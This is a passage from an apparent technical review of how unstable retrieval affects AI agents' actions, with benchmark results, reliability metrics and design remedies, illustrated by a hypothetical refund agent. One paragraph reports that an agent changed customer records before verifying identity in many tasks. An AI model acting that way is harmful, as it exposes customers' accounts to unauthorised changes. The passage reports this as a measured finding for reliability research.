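Supplying the documents raised the number of tasks the agents always solved, but it did not reduce the number they solved only sometimes. Stable retrieval would therefore not have made these agents consistent, because the model's sampling and the simulated customer still varied. Unstable search may still have caused many of the mixed results in the rows with a retriever, since the 27 tasks with mixed results there may differ from those in the rows with supplied documents.

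Shi and colleagues also had a language model explain the failed runs and grouped the explanations. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions, such as assuming that a question about referral bonuses was about credit cards. Another 14.5% involved products whose terms depend on each other, 5% involved doing things in the wrong order, and 4% involved believing a customer's claim without checking it.

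### What better search does to actions

The models in the March test are no longer the strongest available. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tests five other models, most of them small and cheap, on the same 97 tasks. It uses a different simulated customer and a small embedding model as the retriever, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. It also counts how many of the calls that change the bank's records had exactly the right inputs.

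| Model | Tasks solved, documents supplied | Tasks solved, search | Correct changes, documents supplied | Correct changes, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7% | 14.7% | 76.2% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2% | 21.1% | 72.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 5.2% | 49.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 6.2% | 51.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 7.3% | 35.9% | 39.3% |

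For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, supplying the documents removed 45% of the failures, compared with an average of 18% in March. Search problems account for a larger share of failures when a model can use the right documents well, and a weak retriever increases that share further. The best score with supplied documents rose from 39.7% to 52.7%, so the March results understate what a model can do with the right documents.

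Having to search lowered the accuracy of individual changes by only 4 to 12 points for four of the models, and Qwen's accuracy rose slightly. Task success fell much more. A task requires a median of eight changes, and one wrong or missing change fails it. Accuracy also counts only the calls an agent makes, so it does not fall when the agent never finds a tool and leaves out the action.

One unsafe action was more common when the agent had better evidence. Haiku changed a customer's records before verifying the customer's identity in 41.7% of tasks when it was given the documents, compared with 12.5% when it had to search for them. This may be because an agent that cannot find the tools has fewer opportunities to misuse them.

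These figures measure how retrieval quality affects actions. Neither study checks whether an agent's actions differ between runs of the same task in which it retrieved different documents. That an unstable ranking can lead to a wrong payment or a wrongly frozen card is therefore an inference. It is plausible because rankings change and agents act on what they retrieve, but these benchmarks do not estimate how often it happens.

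### Running a research agent twice

Direct evidence on repeated runs comes mostly from agents that write answers. Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice with DR Tulu's search tools on 300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the final answers differed for 29.3% of the questions. On two benchmarks with longer answers, the judged scores differed by 17.1 points for HealthBench and 9.8 points for ResearchQA.

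Shao and colleagues attribute these differences to small variations early in a long run that grow into different final responses. But their test does not separate the model's random choices from changes in the search results, and they had found that Google returned different results when they repeated a query immediately. Some of the variation in the long answers may also come from the judge. Scoring the same runs twice moved the average by at most 1.3 points, but larger differences on single questions can cancel out in an average. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

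More recent agents still vary widely between runs. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a commercial research agent the same prompt ten times. The median Jaccard similarity between pairs of reports was about 0.12 for the organizations and other entities they named, and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. Two reports with 50 citations each would score about 0.01 if they shared one address.

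Total scores can also vary between runs. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), the agent Open Deep Search answered 80, 88 and 93 of the same 150 questions correctly in three runs. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports much steadier averages for agents that browse live websites, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points across three runs. But a full round of that test has up to 2,524 tasks, and with that many, the average would have a standard deviation of only about one point even if every task were a coin toss. The steady average is therefore no evidence that an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a given task.

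### Training an agent to check its own searches

Fu and colleagues tried to make agents better at recovering from a bad search. They first measured the problem by running agents twice on 3,197 questions. GPT-4o answered 8.3% of the questions correctly in only one run. For agents built on Qwen2.5, which had received only brief training in the search format, such questions were about as common as, or more common than, those answered correctly both times.

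The 8.3% understates how many questions had an uncertain outcome. Two runs disagree most often when the agent has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and even then they disagree only half the time. At least about 17% of the questions must therefore have been uncertain for GPT-4o.

Fu and colleagues then replaced a single word in the agents' queries with a synonym, added a word or deleted one. The cosine similarity between the old and new search results often fell below 0.6. This shows that the retrieved content changed, but not whether it got worse.

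The RE-Searcher agent has to state a goal with every query. After reading the results, it writes "true" if they meet the goal. Otherwise, it writes "false" and revises the query. In one run, a search returned a novel with the same title as the work it was looking for. The agent detected the mismatch, changed one keyword and found the right page.

Training started with about 1,000 example runs written by GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct final answers, proper formatting, and verdicts on searches that agreed with GPT-4o-mini's. Without the reward for agreement, the agent's verdicts were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Telling an agent to reflect may therefore achieve little unless it is also trained to judge well.

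The 7-billion-parameter version answered 8.7% of the questions correctly in only one of two runs, close to GPT-4o's rate. The rate for Search-R1, a similar agent without the self-checks, was about 3 percentage points higher. Average accuracy over seven datasets improved less, from 43.1% for the best Search-R1 version to 44.9%.

Fu and colleagues also altered the first query of each run by one word and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The rate was 8.57 points lower for RE-Searcher than for Search-R1 with the same base model. However, some correct answers would have become wrong on a second run even without the alteration, and the count leaves out wrong answers that became right. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are both from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current search agents.

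The method raises the chance of recovery in the model of runs on and off track, but only from errors the agent can recognize. If the refund agent's goal is to find the refund period, the outdated 30-day rule satisfies that goal. A better goal would be to find the period that applies today, but the agent would still need a date on the article to tell the outdated rule from the current one.

### Searching an agent's own memory

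Some agents save notes from past conversations and search them later, so a retrieval error could persist after the run in which it occurred. If the refund agent reads the 30-day rule and saves "refund period: 30 days", it may retrieve that note next month, after the shop has deleted the old article. This example is hypothetical, but tests show that agents often fail to keep stored facts up to date.

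*MEME* (2026) tests six memory systems on 100 simulated histories, each about 35,000 tokens long. In one type of question, a user first states a rule, such as switching to another medicine if a diagnosis changes, and later reports the new diagnosis. The system should then name the new medicine. On average, the six systems answered 3% of these questions correctly, compared with 62% of questions that asked them to repeat an unchanged detail word for word.

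Most systems had stored both the rule and the change, but they either failed to retrieve the change or did not use it after retrieving it. The same model, GPT-4.1 mini, also scored 3% when it received the entire history without any search, so retrieval failures do not fully explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91% accuracy across all six question types when it received only the relevant facts, which shows that a strong model can do the reasoning once someone has selected the evidence.

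When users asked them to forget a fact, the six systems handled the request correctly only 17% of the time on average. To count as correct, a system had to know the fact beforehand and stop reporting it afterwards.

The failures on dependent facts persisted across five runs, so they were mostly consistent errors rather than instability. Results varied most for the system that answers by running its own loop of searches. The benchmark grades only answers, so any effect of unstable memory on actions is again an inference.

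### Reading saved tool output

Agents also search the output of their own tools. When a tool returns a long report, the software may save it as a file and give the model a short index instead. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator that always gives the same output for the same input. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, either with the report in the model's input or with a table of contents from which they could open sections.

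With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models usually answered from a second file that they had told the simulator to write. Both files contained the same result, but the agent's file gave more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent wrongly chose 2.750 because it cut off the last digits instead of rounding.

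Because the simulator is deterministic, Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and see where each answer went wrong:

| GPT-5.2 | Report in the input | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% |

In a stricter test on 131 questions, GPT-5.2 was stopped after its first successful simulation, and each run was then continued twice, once with the report in the input and once with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Both continuations followed the same simulation, so the 9.4-point difference came from how the agent received the simulation's output.

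Final accuracy can hide this behavior. GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% of runs, but its overall accuracy did not detectably fall, partly because its simulations produced the right value more often in that setting.

Both files were available in every run, so the cause here was the agent's choice of file, not an unstable ranking. Telling agents to round correctly did not help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source did. Agents that then saw the right value gave it as their answer about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 became as accurate as it was with the full report in its input, while GPT-5.1 recovered only part of its lost accuracy.

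## How to measure retrieval instability in an agent

If the refund agent pays one customer on Monday and turns down an identical request on Tuesday, the cause could be the shop's articles, the search service, the agent's queries or how the model read the results. To tell these apart, a tester has to change one at a time and keep the others fixed.

### One test for each cause

Before the first run, testers should record exactly what they are testing. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose recording the model version, the software around the model, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment and the date. They argue that a material change, such as a model update or a new tool, can invalidate earlier test results. For a search agent, the record should also include the snapshot, the embedding model, the document-splitting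 method and the value of k. The log of each run should contain every query, ranked list and tool call, as well as the final state of the shop's records.

| Test | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the input | Wording, snapshot and settings | Nothing on purpose |
| Reword the input | Meaning, snapshot and settings | The customer's wording |
| Change the snapshot | Wording and settings | The collection or its index |
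| Freeze the evidence | Wording and retrieved text | Only the model's output |
| Freeze the query | The exact search terms | Only the search service |

The tester needs to run the first test, which measures repeat noise, for every wording and snapshot, because an agent may be steady on one and erratic on another. Alternating between the old and new conditions also helps. If all the old runs come first, an unannounced change by the model's provider could look like an effect of the new snapshot.

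Freezing the evidence is easy for a system that searches once, but an agent may write a query that has no saved result. The simplest solution is to give the agent everything it retrieved in an earlier run and have it only decide what to do. The tester should repeat this with several saved sets of evidence, because a model may always decline the refund when the evidence contains only the 14-day rule but decide inconsistently when it also contains the 30-day rule.

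Freezing the query takes the least compute of these tests because the first step doesn't use the model. A program sends each saved query to the search service twice and compares the lists of results. The tester runs the model only if the lists differ, giving it both to see whether its action changes.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used this approach on agents that operate a desktop computer. Removing the randomness from token sampling made two small models more consistent and a third less so. Clarifying the instructions had a more obvious benefit, so sampling was not the only source of variation. Clearer instructions raised the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-5 solved in all three runs from 45% to 58%.

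### Dividing the variation among causes

Suppose the shop tests 200 refund requests in pairs of runs and counts how often the two runs take different actions. These results are invented:

| Wording | Snapshot | Queries | Retrieved text | Pairs with different actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Saved | Saved | 4% |
| Same | Same | Saved | New search | 6% |
| Same | Same | Agent's choice | New search | 10% |
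| Different | Same | Agent's choice | New search | 16% |
| Same | Different | Agent's choice | New search | 15% |
| Different | Different | Agent's choice | New search | 27% |

The model alone accounts for 4 points of disagreement. The search service adds 2 points, and letting the agent write its own queries adds another 4, which brings the repeat noise to 10%. If that noise is the same for every wording and snapshot, rewording adds 6 points and the new snapshot adds 5.

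Together, the two changes should then produce 21% disagreement, but the table has 27%. The extra 6 points come from an interaction: the effect of one change depends on the other. Suppose the 14-day rule ranks second and the agent sees four articles. Rewording the request and adding the shop's new articles each push the rule down two places. Either change alone leaves it in fourth place, where the agent still sees it, but both together push it down to sixth, where the agent doesn't.

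No calculation can determine which of the two changes caused that error. If the tester changes the wording first, rewording is assigned 6 points and the snapshot 11. In the opposite order, the snapshot is assigned 5 and rewording 12. Averaging the two orders gives 9 points for rewording and 8 for the snapshot, but splitting the interaction equally is only a convention. An interaction can also be negative, as when either change alone removes the rule from the results and making both does no further damage.

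An exact split is possible when one source of variation follows another. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the law of total variance to separate differences between the systems an automated process produces from noise in testing each one. The same law applies to an outcome Y, such as success or failure on one task, and the evidence E that the agent retrieved:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(Y\mid E)\right]+\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid E]\right)$$

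The first term is the variation that remains when the evidence is fixed, and the second is the variation due to changes in the evidence. Suppose the agent finds the 14-day rule in 70% of runs. It decides correctly 90% of the time with the rule and 20% without it, for an overall success rate of 69%. The total variance is 0.214, with 0.111 from the first term and 0.103 from the second, so search accounts for 48% of the variance. The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance, or 43%, and it falls to 22% if both always receive the same evidence.

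Even this share depends on the model as well as the search tool. If the search results stayed the same but the model always decided correctly when it had the rule and never when it didn't, search's share would rise to 100%. The model also writes the queries, which affect the evidence that the search returns.

When causes do not occur in sequence, statisticians estimate their interactions separately. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) does this for 29,923 results from 54 models, using terms for how well a particular model works with particular software or on a particular task. This is useful because each source of variation calls for a different remedy, according to *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents. In the shop's case, a better index will not fix a model that switches between two rules it has already read.

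### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k to measure whether an agent handles the same case correctly in repeated runs, which an average success rate does not show. If an agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, independently in each run, it succeeds in all k runs with probability pᵢᵏ. Pass^k is the average of this probability over M tasks.

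The tester does not know pᵢ, but can run each task n times and count the successes, cᵢ. Of the C(n,k) ways to choose k runs from n, C(cᵢ,k) contain only successes. The estimate is therefore

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^{\,k}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a task succeeds in six of ten runs, its estimate for k = 4 is 15/210, or 7%. Raising the observed rate to the fourth power gives 13%, but this simpler method overestimates on average. For a task with a true success rate of 60%, the correct value is 13%. Over many sets of ten runs, the formula above averages 13%, while the simpler method averages 18%. More runs reduce the error. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gives both formulas, ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. With 20 runs, the simpler method would average 16% for a task with a true success rate of 60%.

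Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time in different ways. Agent A always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Success in both of 2 runs | 60% | 36% |
| Success in all of 4 runs | 60% | 13% |
| Success in all of 8 runs | 60% | 2% |
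| At least one success in 4 runs | 60% | 97% |

The shop can learn which cases agent A gets wrong and send them to a person, but it can't do this for agent B, which could fail on any case. If a program could recognize B's mistakes, the shop could let B try again and reach 97%, but the shop can't take back a payment to retry it. Unstable retrieval would produce B's pattern, and a missing article would produce A's. Neither pattern proves the cause, because a model with perfect evidence can also fail either at random or every time.

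Real agents fall between these extremes. In the desktop tests, the agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. It had mixed results on about 42% of the tasks and never solved the other 22% or so.

Pass^k mixes consistency with ability, since an agent that always fails is consistent but scores zero. *SEATauBench* (2026) therefore divides pass^k by the average success rate. For k = 3, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. The correction is only partial, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.81.

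### A framework for agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences. Its framework has twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency and robustness are the most relevant to retrieval. The researchers later extended the tests to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

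Outcome consistency depends on the observed success rate p̂ for each of M tasks:

$$C=1-\frac{4}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{p}_i\,(1-\hat{p}_i)$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 with four successes and 0.04 with three. With only five runs, an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2, so in practice the scale starts there rather than at zero.

Two other measures compare the agent's actions across runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the refund agent searches twice and then pays in one run, but searches, pays and searches again in another. Each type of action occurs equally often in both runs, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits over three actions, so the order score is 1 −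 2/3, or about 0.33. The order matters here because the agent in the second run paid before it had finished searching. Another measure is how much cost and time vary.

Robustness is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. To change the conditions, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, reformatted the tools' inputs and outputs, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

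The tests covered 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each task had five repeated runs and five paraphrases, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low even for recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures and format changes well, but sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely.

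These measures would miss much of the instability in retrieval. None of them compares the retrieved documents, so two runs that search and then pay look identical even if one retrieved the 14-day rule and the other the 30-day rule. The robustness ratio is an average, so gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. On GAIA, changes in the live web may also have added to the variation between runs. A tester can keep the framework's repeated runs and paraphrases but should also log the retrieved documents and compare results task by task.

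### How much of the variation lies between tasks

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance within a task. Agent A, which always fails on the same tasks, has an ICC of 1. Agent B has an ICC of 0, since its tasks differ only by chance.

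Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC with 64 trials per question. They used GAIA and 50 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Their figures also make it possible to calculate how often two runs disagreed about a question, with one right and the other wrong, which is 2σ_w²:

| Test | Model with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Pairs that disagree |
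|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, but the last column shows that GPT-5's runs disagreed about twice as often. GPT-4o nearly always failed, so its results varied little between runs. Its success rate also varied little between questions, which made its ICC low. An ICC therefore depends on the tasks as well as the agent, and two ICCs are hard to compare without the variances used to calculate them. For a shop that wants to know how often customers with the same case get different decisions, the disagreement rate is a more direct measure.

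### How many runs to make

Rabanser and colleagues' protocol uses five runs per task and five paraphrases, though they do not argue that five is enough for every purpose. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates settled at those trial counts. On the hardest GAIA questions, for example, GPT-4o's estimated ICC fell from 0.38 with four trials to 0.34 with eight, 0.32 with 16 and 0.30 with 64.

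Part of that slow decline comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the tasks' average scores as σ_b². With T trials, that variance also includes σ_w²/T of noise. Adding this noise to the figures for 64 trials predicts an ICC of about 0.40 with four trials, 0.35 with eight and 0.33 with 16, close to the reported values. Subtracting σ_w²/T would remove this error, so a tester may need fewer than 32 trials to estimate the ICC itself.

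The right number of runs per task also depends on what is being measured. When the total number of runs is fixed, Mustahsan and colleagues advise estimating average accuracy from as many tasks as possible, with fewer runs of each. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. But detecting instability requires at least two runs of each task.

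To find out which tasks are unreliable, the tester needs more repeats. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) plans the number of runs with the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single run has an ICC of ρ, the average of n runs has a reliability of

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With an ICC of 0.77, three runs are enough for a reliability of 0.9. With 0.30, it takes 21.

Rare errors take even more runs to detect. If the refund agent wrongly pays in 5% of runs on a certain case, five runs have only a 23% chance of catching the error. Ten runs have a 40% chance, 32 have an 81% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Cases that involve large or irreversible payments are therefore worth repeating more often than the others.

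An overall benchmark score can change by chance, so before-and-after comparisons need care. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. A two-point drop in a single run on a new snapshot is therefore weak evidence that the new snapshot made the agent worse. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing several runs and calculating how many are needed from the smallest effect the tester wants to detect.

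Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about an agent's average performance. Suppose agent A does 100 tasks ten times each and always gets the same result on a given task. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points, but the repeats add no information, so the correct figure is 4.9 points. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) avoids this mistake with a paired bootstrap. This method draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all runs of each drawn task for both systems, and recalculates the difference between the systems. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the difference varies.

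The same pairing helps to detect a change that the average hides. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used, counts the tasks that became reliable, b, and those that stopped being reliable, c:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If a new snapshot makes 10 refund cases reliable and 30 unreliable, χ² is 400/40 = 10, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. If 20 cases move in each direction, χ² is zero even though 40 cases have changed, so the tester should report both counts along with χ².

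### Fixed collections and live search

A test on the live web matches the conditions a web-searching agent will meet, but nobody can repeat it exactly. Shao and colleagues found that more than two of Google's top ten results changed even when they repeated a query immediately. A fixed document collection removes that variation, so any remaining difference between runs must have another cause.

*BrowseComp-Plus* pairs questions written for the live web with a fixed set of web pages. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and searched for pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages contained enough evidence and searching for more where they did not. To make the test harder, the set also includes pages that Google returned for parts of each question. On average, a question has 6.1 documents with evidence and 76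 misleading ones.

Because the evidence is known, a tester can hold it fixed by giving the model the supporting documents directly. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly with all the supporting documents, 35.4% when it searched with a strong dense retriever, and 14.6% when it searched with BM25. Nearly all of its errors therefore came from search, but the comparison does not show whether the search was unstable or consistently bad.

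The test bed can also simulate a new snapshot. In one experiment, adding about 9.7 million web pages made the collection nearly 100 times as large. The accuracy of an agent using Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, possibly because the larger collection gave better estimates of how rare each word is. The effect of the update thus depended on the retriever, which is an example of an interaction. These scores are low, however, and the agent made only about one search per question.

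Fixed test conditions can also cause the same failures in every run. In the main tests, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer was missing from that part of every document marked as containing it. Repeating the test would reproduce these failures, which would look like a stable weakness of the agent.

A document collection built around a benchmark's questions may also differ from one that developed independently of them. Newer benchmark versions address this. *CORE* (2026) uses one version with 232 questions and about 6.1 million Wikipedia pages, and another that pairs BrowseComp-Plus questions with an independently built web collection.

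*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a fixed substitute for a web search engine, which searches two saved parts of the web, one with about 87 million English pages from 2022 and one with more than 180 million from late 2024. Repeating a query returns the same ranking. The service also supplies each page as it was when saved, so later edits cannot change the evidence.

They tested five research agents on 1,000 questions with both their usual commercial search and the fixed service. The agents' overall ranking stayed mostly the same, but results for individual questions changed much more, especially how well the cited pages supported the agents' claims. This resembles a test that changes only the search service, but the agents could still write different queries and the models' outputs could still vary. Without two runs on the same service as a baseline, it is unclear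 how much of the change came from search.

Fixed collections go out of date and cannot test questions about recent events, so many researchers use both fixed and live tests. *QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used BrowseComp-Plus and three benchmarks with online search to test a method for shortening an agent's input, and reported averages over five runs. Fixed tests are better for finding causes, while live tests are better for estimating how often users will see a problem. In a live test, the tester should run the old and new agents at the same time and save every result for use in later fixed tests. The choice is easier for the refund shop because its agent searches the shop's own help articles. Tests on a saved copy are repeatable, and they stay realistic until the articles are next edited.

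### What can distort the results

A paraphrase may change the meaning of a question. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) created ambiguous questions by replacing a distinctive detail with one that several people or things share. A careless paraphrase can do this by accident. If "Can I return an unopened kettle?" becomes "Can I return a kettle?", a different rule may apply, and the agent would be right to search for other articles or ask the customer. Someone should therefore read the paraphrases before the test and remove any that change the correct answer. The ambiguous ones can go into a separate test of whether the agent asks for clarification.

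Errors by model judges also distort disagreement rates. Let D be the true rate at which answers differ, f the share of equivalent answers that the judge calls different, and m the share of different answers that it calls equivalent. The measured rate is

$$D_{\text{measured}}=(1-m)D+f(1-D)$$

With f at 5% and m at 10%, a true rate of 10% appears as 13.5%, and a true rate of 20% appears as 22%. Subtracting repeat noise, as in excess answer churn, removes most of this error, giving a measured difference of 8.5 points when the true difference is 10. This works only if the judge is equally accurate under both conditions, which it may not be if an update makes the answers longer or vaguer.

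A sample of human ratings can reveal such problems. In the DeepResearchGym study, agreement between the model judge and people ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but all seven raters had co-written the paper. Where possible, checking the result directly is safer than using a judge, for example by looking up whether the shop's records contain a refund. Even then, the answer key can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

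Evaluators need to decide in advance how to count technical failures. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, excluded runs that failed because of problems such as exhausted credit or a crashed test environment. Even so, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial success and failure over five runs. Mustahsan and colleagues instead counted timeouts as wrong answers. Excluding timeouts makes sense when looking for causes, but customers experience them as failures, so an estimate of everyday reliability should include them.

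Answers can differ and still be acceptable. One run may correctly tell the customer to print a return label, and another to collect one at the post office. For open research questions, two good reports may choose different examples and sources. Evaluators should therefore decide which differences count as instability before anyone sees the results. For the refund agent, these would be differences in the decision, the amount, and any instruction that could cost the customer money.

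Low overlap between result lists can also be harmless. In Ning and Li's study, most answers stayed the same when about 85% of the evidence was replaced. Lists that overlap heavily can still differ in the one result that matters, as the refund agent's lists did on Monday and Tuesday. Each comparison of two runs should therefore record the overlap, whether the deciding document appeared in both lists, and whether the agent took the same action. If the 14-day rule is missing from one list but the agent declines the refund both times, the tester has found a risk that has not yet caused an error.

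## Design choices that limit the effect

A developer can limit the damage from unstable search at several points between a customer's request and the agent's action. Researchers have tested some of the measures below on complete agents and others only on search results, while the rest have only reasoning to support them. Most of the agent tests measured how often agents succeeded, not how often repeated runs agreed.

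| Measure | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting requests | Customers' wording | Tested on agents |
| Fixed query forms | Customers' wording, the agent's choice of words | Reasoned but untested |
| Planning all searches in advance | The agent's search decisions | Tested on agents |
| Merging results from several wordings | Wording | Tested only on retrieval |
| Combined lexical and dense search | Weaknesses of a single retriever | Tested only on retrieval |
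| Keyword tool, reranker or longer list | Rank changes near the cutoff | Tested on agents |
| Snapshot releases and rollback | Changes to the collection or index | Reasoned but untested |
| Caching | Variation between repeats | Reasoned but untested |
| Procedures that are always loaded | Evidence that search misses | Tested on agents |
| Lookup by exact key | Dependence on a ranking | Reasoned but untested |
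| Identity check inside the tool | Actions taken too early | Tested on agents |
| Second search, rule check, human review | Actions based on wrong or missing evidence | Reasoned but untested |
| Evidence logs | None directly, but they help find the cause | Reasoned but untested |

All of these work with existing models. Training is a separate option, as with Con-RAG, Stable-RAG and RE-Searcher.

### Giving queries a standard form

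The shop could have software turn every refund request into a short standard form with fields for topic, product type and reason. "Can I get my money back?" and "What is your refund period?" would then produce the same query and, on an unchanged index, the same results. Some variation would remain because a model has to fill in the form and may file similar requests under "refund" and "exchange", but its choice among ten topics is easier to test than free text.

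A fixed rule could also set the number of searches. Gupta and colleagues suggest making an agent's search-planning decisions depend only on the query, but have not evaluated the effect.

Rewriting a request can also damage it. Zhao and Li compared agents given an unchanged request with agents given one that software had first prepared in one of five ways: rewriting the request, planning the steps, fetching evidence, asking the user a question or adding written skills. Across 5,070 paired comparisons with two open models of 4 and 20 billion parameters, scores were higher with preparation in 11.0% of cases, lower in 6.1% and the same in 82.9%. Some scores fell because the preparation itself failed.

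With the smaller model, rewriting helped on 8 of 78 tool-use tasks, hurt on 8 and made no difference on 62. One rewrite kept a meeting's ID but turned a request to delete the meeting into a request for confirmation, so the agent no longer took the required action. An automatic check had approved the rewrite because the names and numbers were intact. The shop could reduce this risk by using the standard form only for searching and giving the model the customer's original message.

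Rewriting a request cannot supply a missing detail that determines which rule applies. Asking the user helped more when information was missing than on other requests, by 14.5 points with the smaller model and 8.4 with the larger. Asking also adds a turn to the conversation.

An agent can also plan all its tool calls before making the first one. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues tested this in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), with four models on questions about databases and Wikipedia. The agents made a new plan only if a call failed. They were about as accurate as agents that decided one step at a time, but the step-by-step agents used two to three times as many tokens.

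Planning ahead leaves fewer decisions at which two runs can diverge, but Otani and colleagues report accuracy and cost, not whether runs agree. The method suits well-defined tasks better than exploratory ones. It also would not catch the shop's outdated 30-day rule, because a search that returns that rule has not failed.

### Merging several searches

An agent can search with two wordings and merge the results, so that a document one wording ranks too low has a second chance. The usual method is reciprocal rank fusion, which *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) credits to Cormack and colleagues. If r_i(d) is the rank of document d in list i, its merged score is

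$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

A document adds nothing for a list it does not appear in. Suppose the refund agent searches for "refund period unwanted item" and "how long to return something after changing my mind", and gets six results for each:

| Article | First list | Second list | Score | Merged rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to send an item back | 1 | 2 | 0.03252 | 1 |
| Refund rule, 14 days (current) | 5 | 3 | 0.03126 | 2 |
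| Refunds on sale items | 3 | 6 | 0.03102 | 3 |
| Refund rule, 30 days (outdated) | 4 | 5 | 0.03101 | 4 |
| Canceling an order | – | 1 | 0.01639 | 5 |
| When a refund reaches your account | 2 | – | 0.01613 | 6 |

The 14-day rule scores 1/65 + 1/63, which lifts it to second place. With the first wording alone, it would have missed the top four. But the outdated rule is also in the merged top four, so the agent still has to choose between the two.

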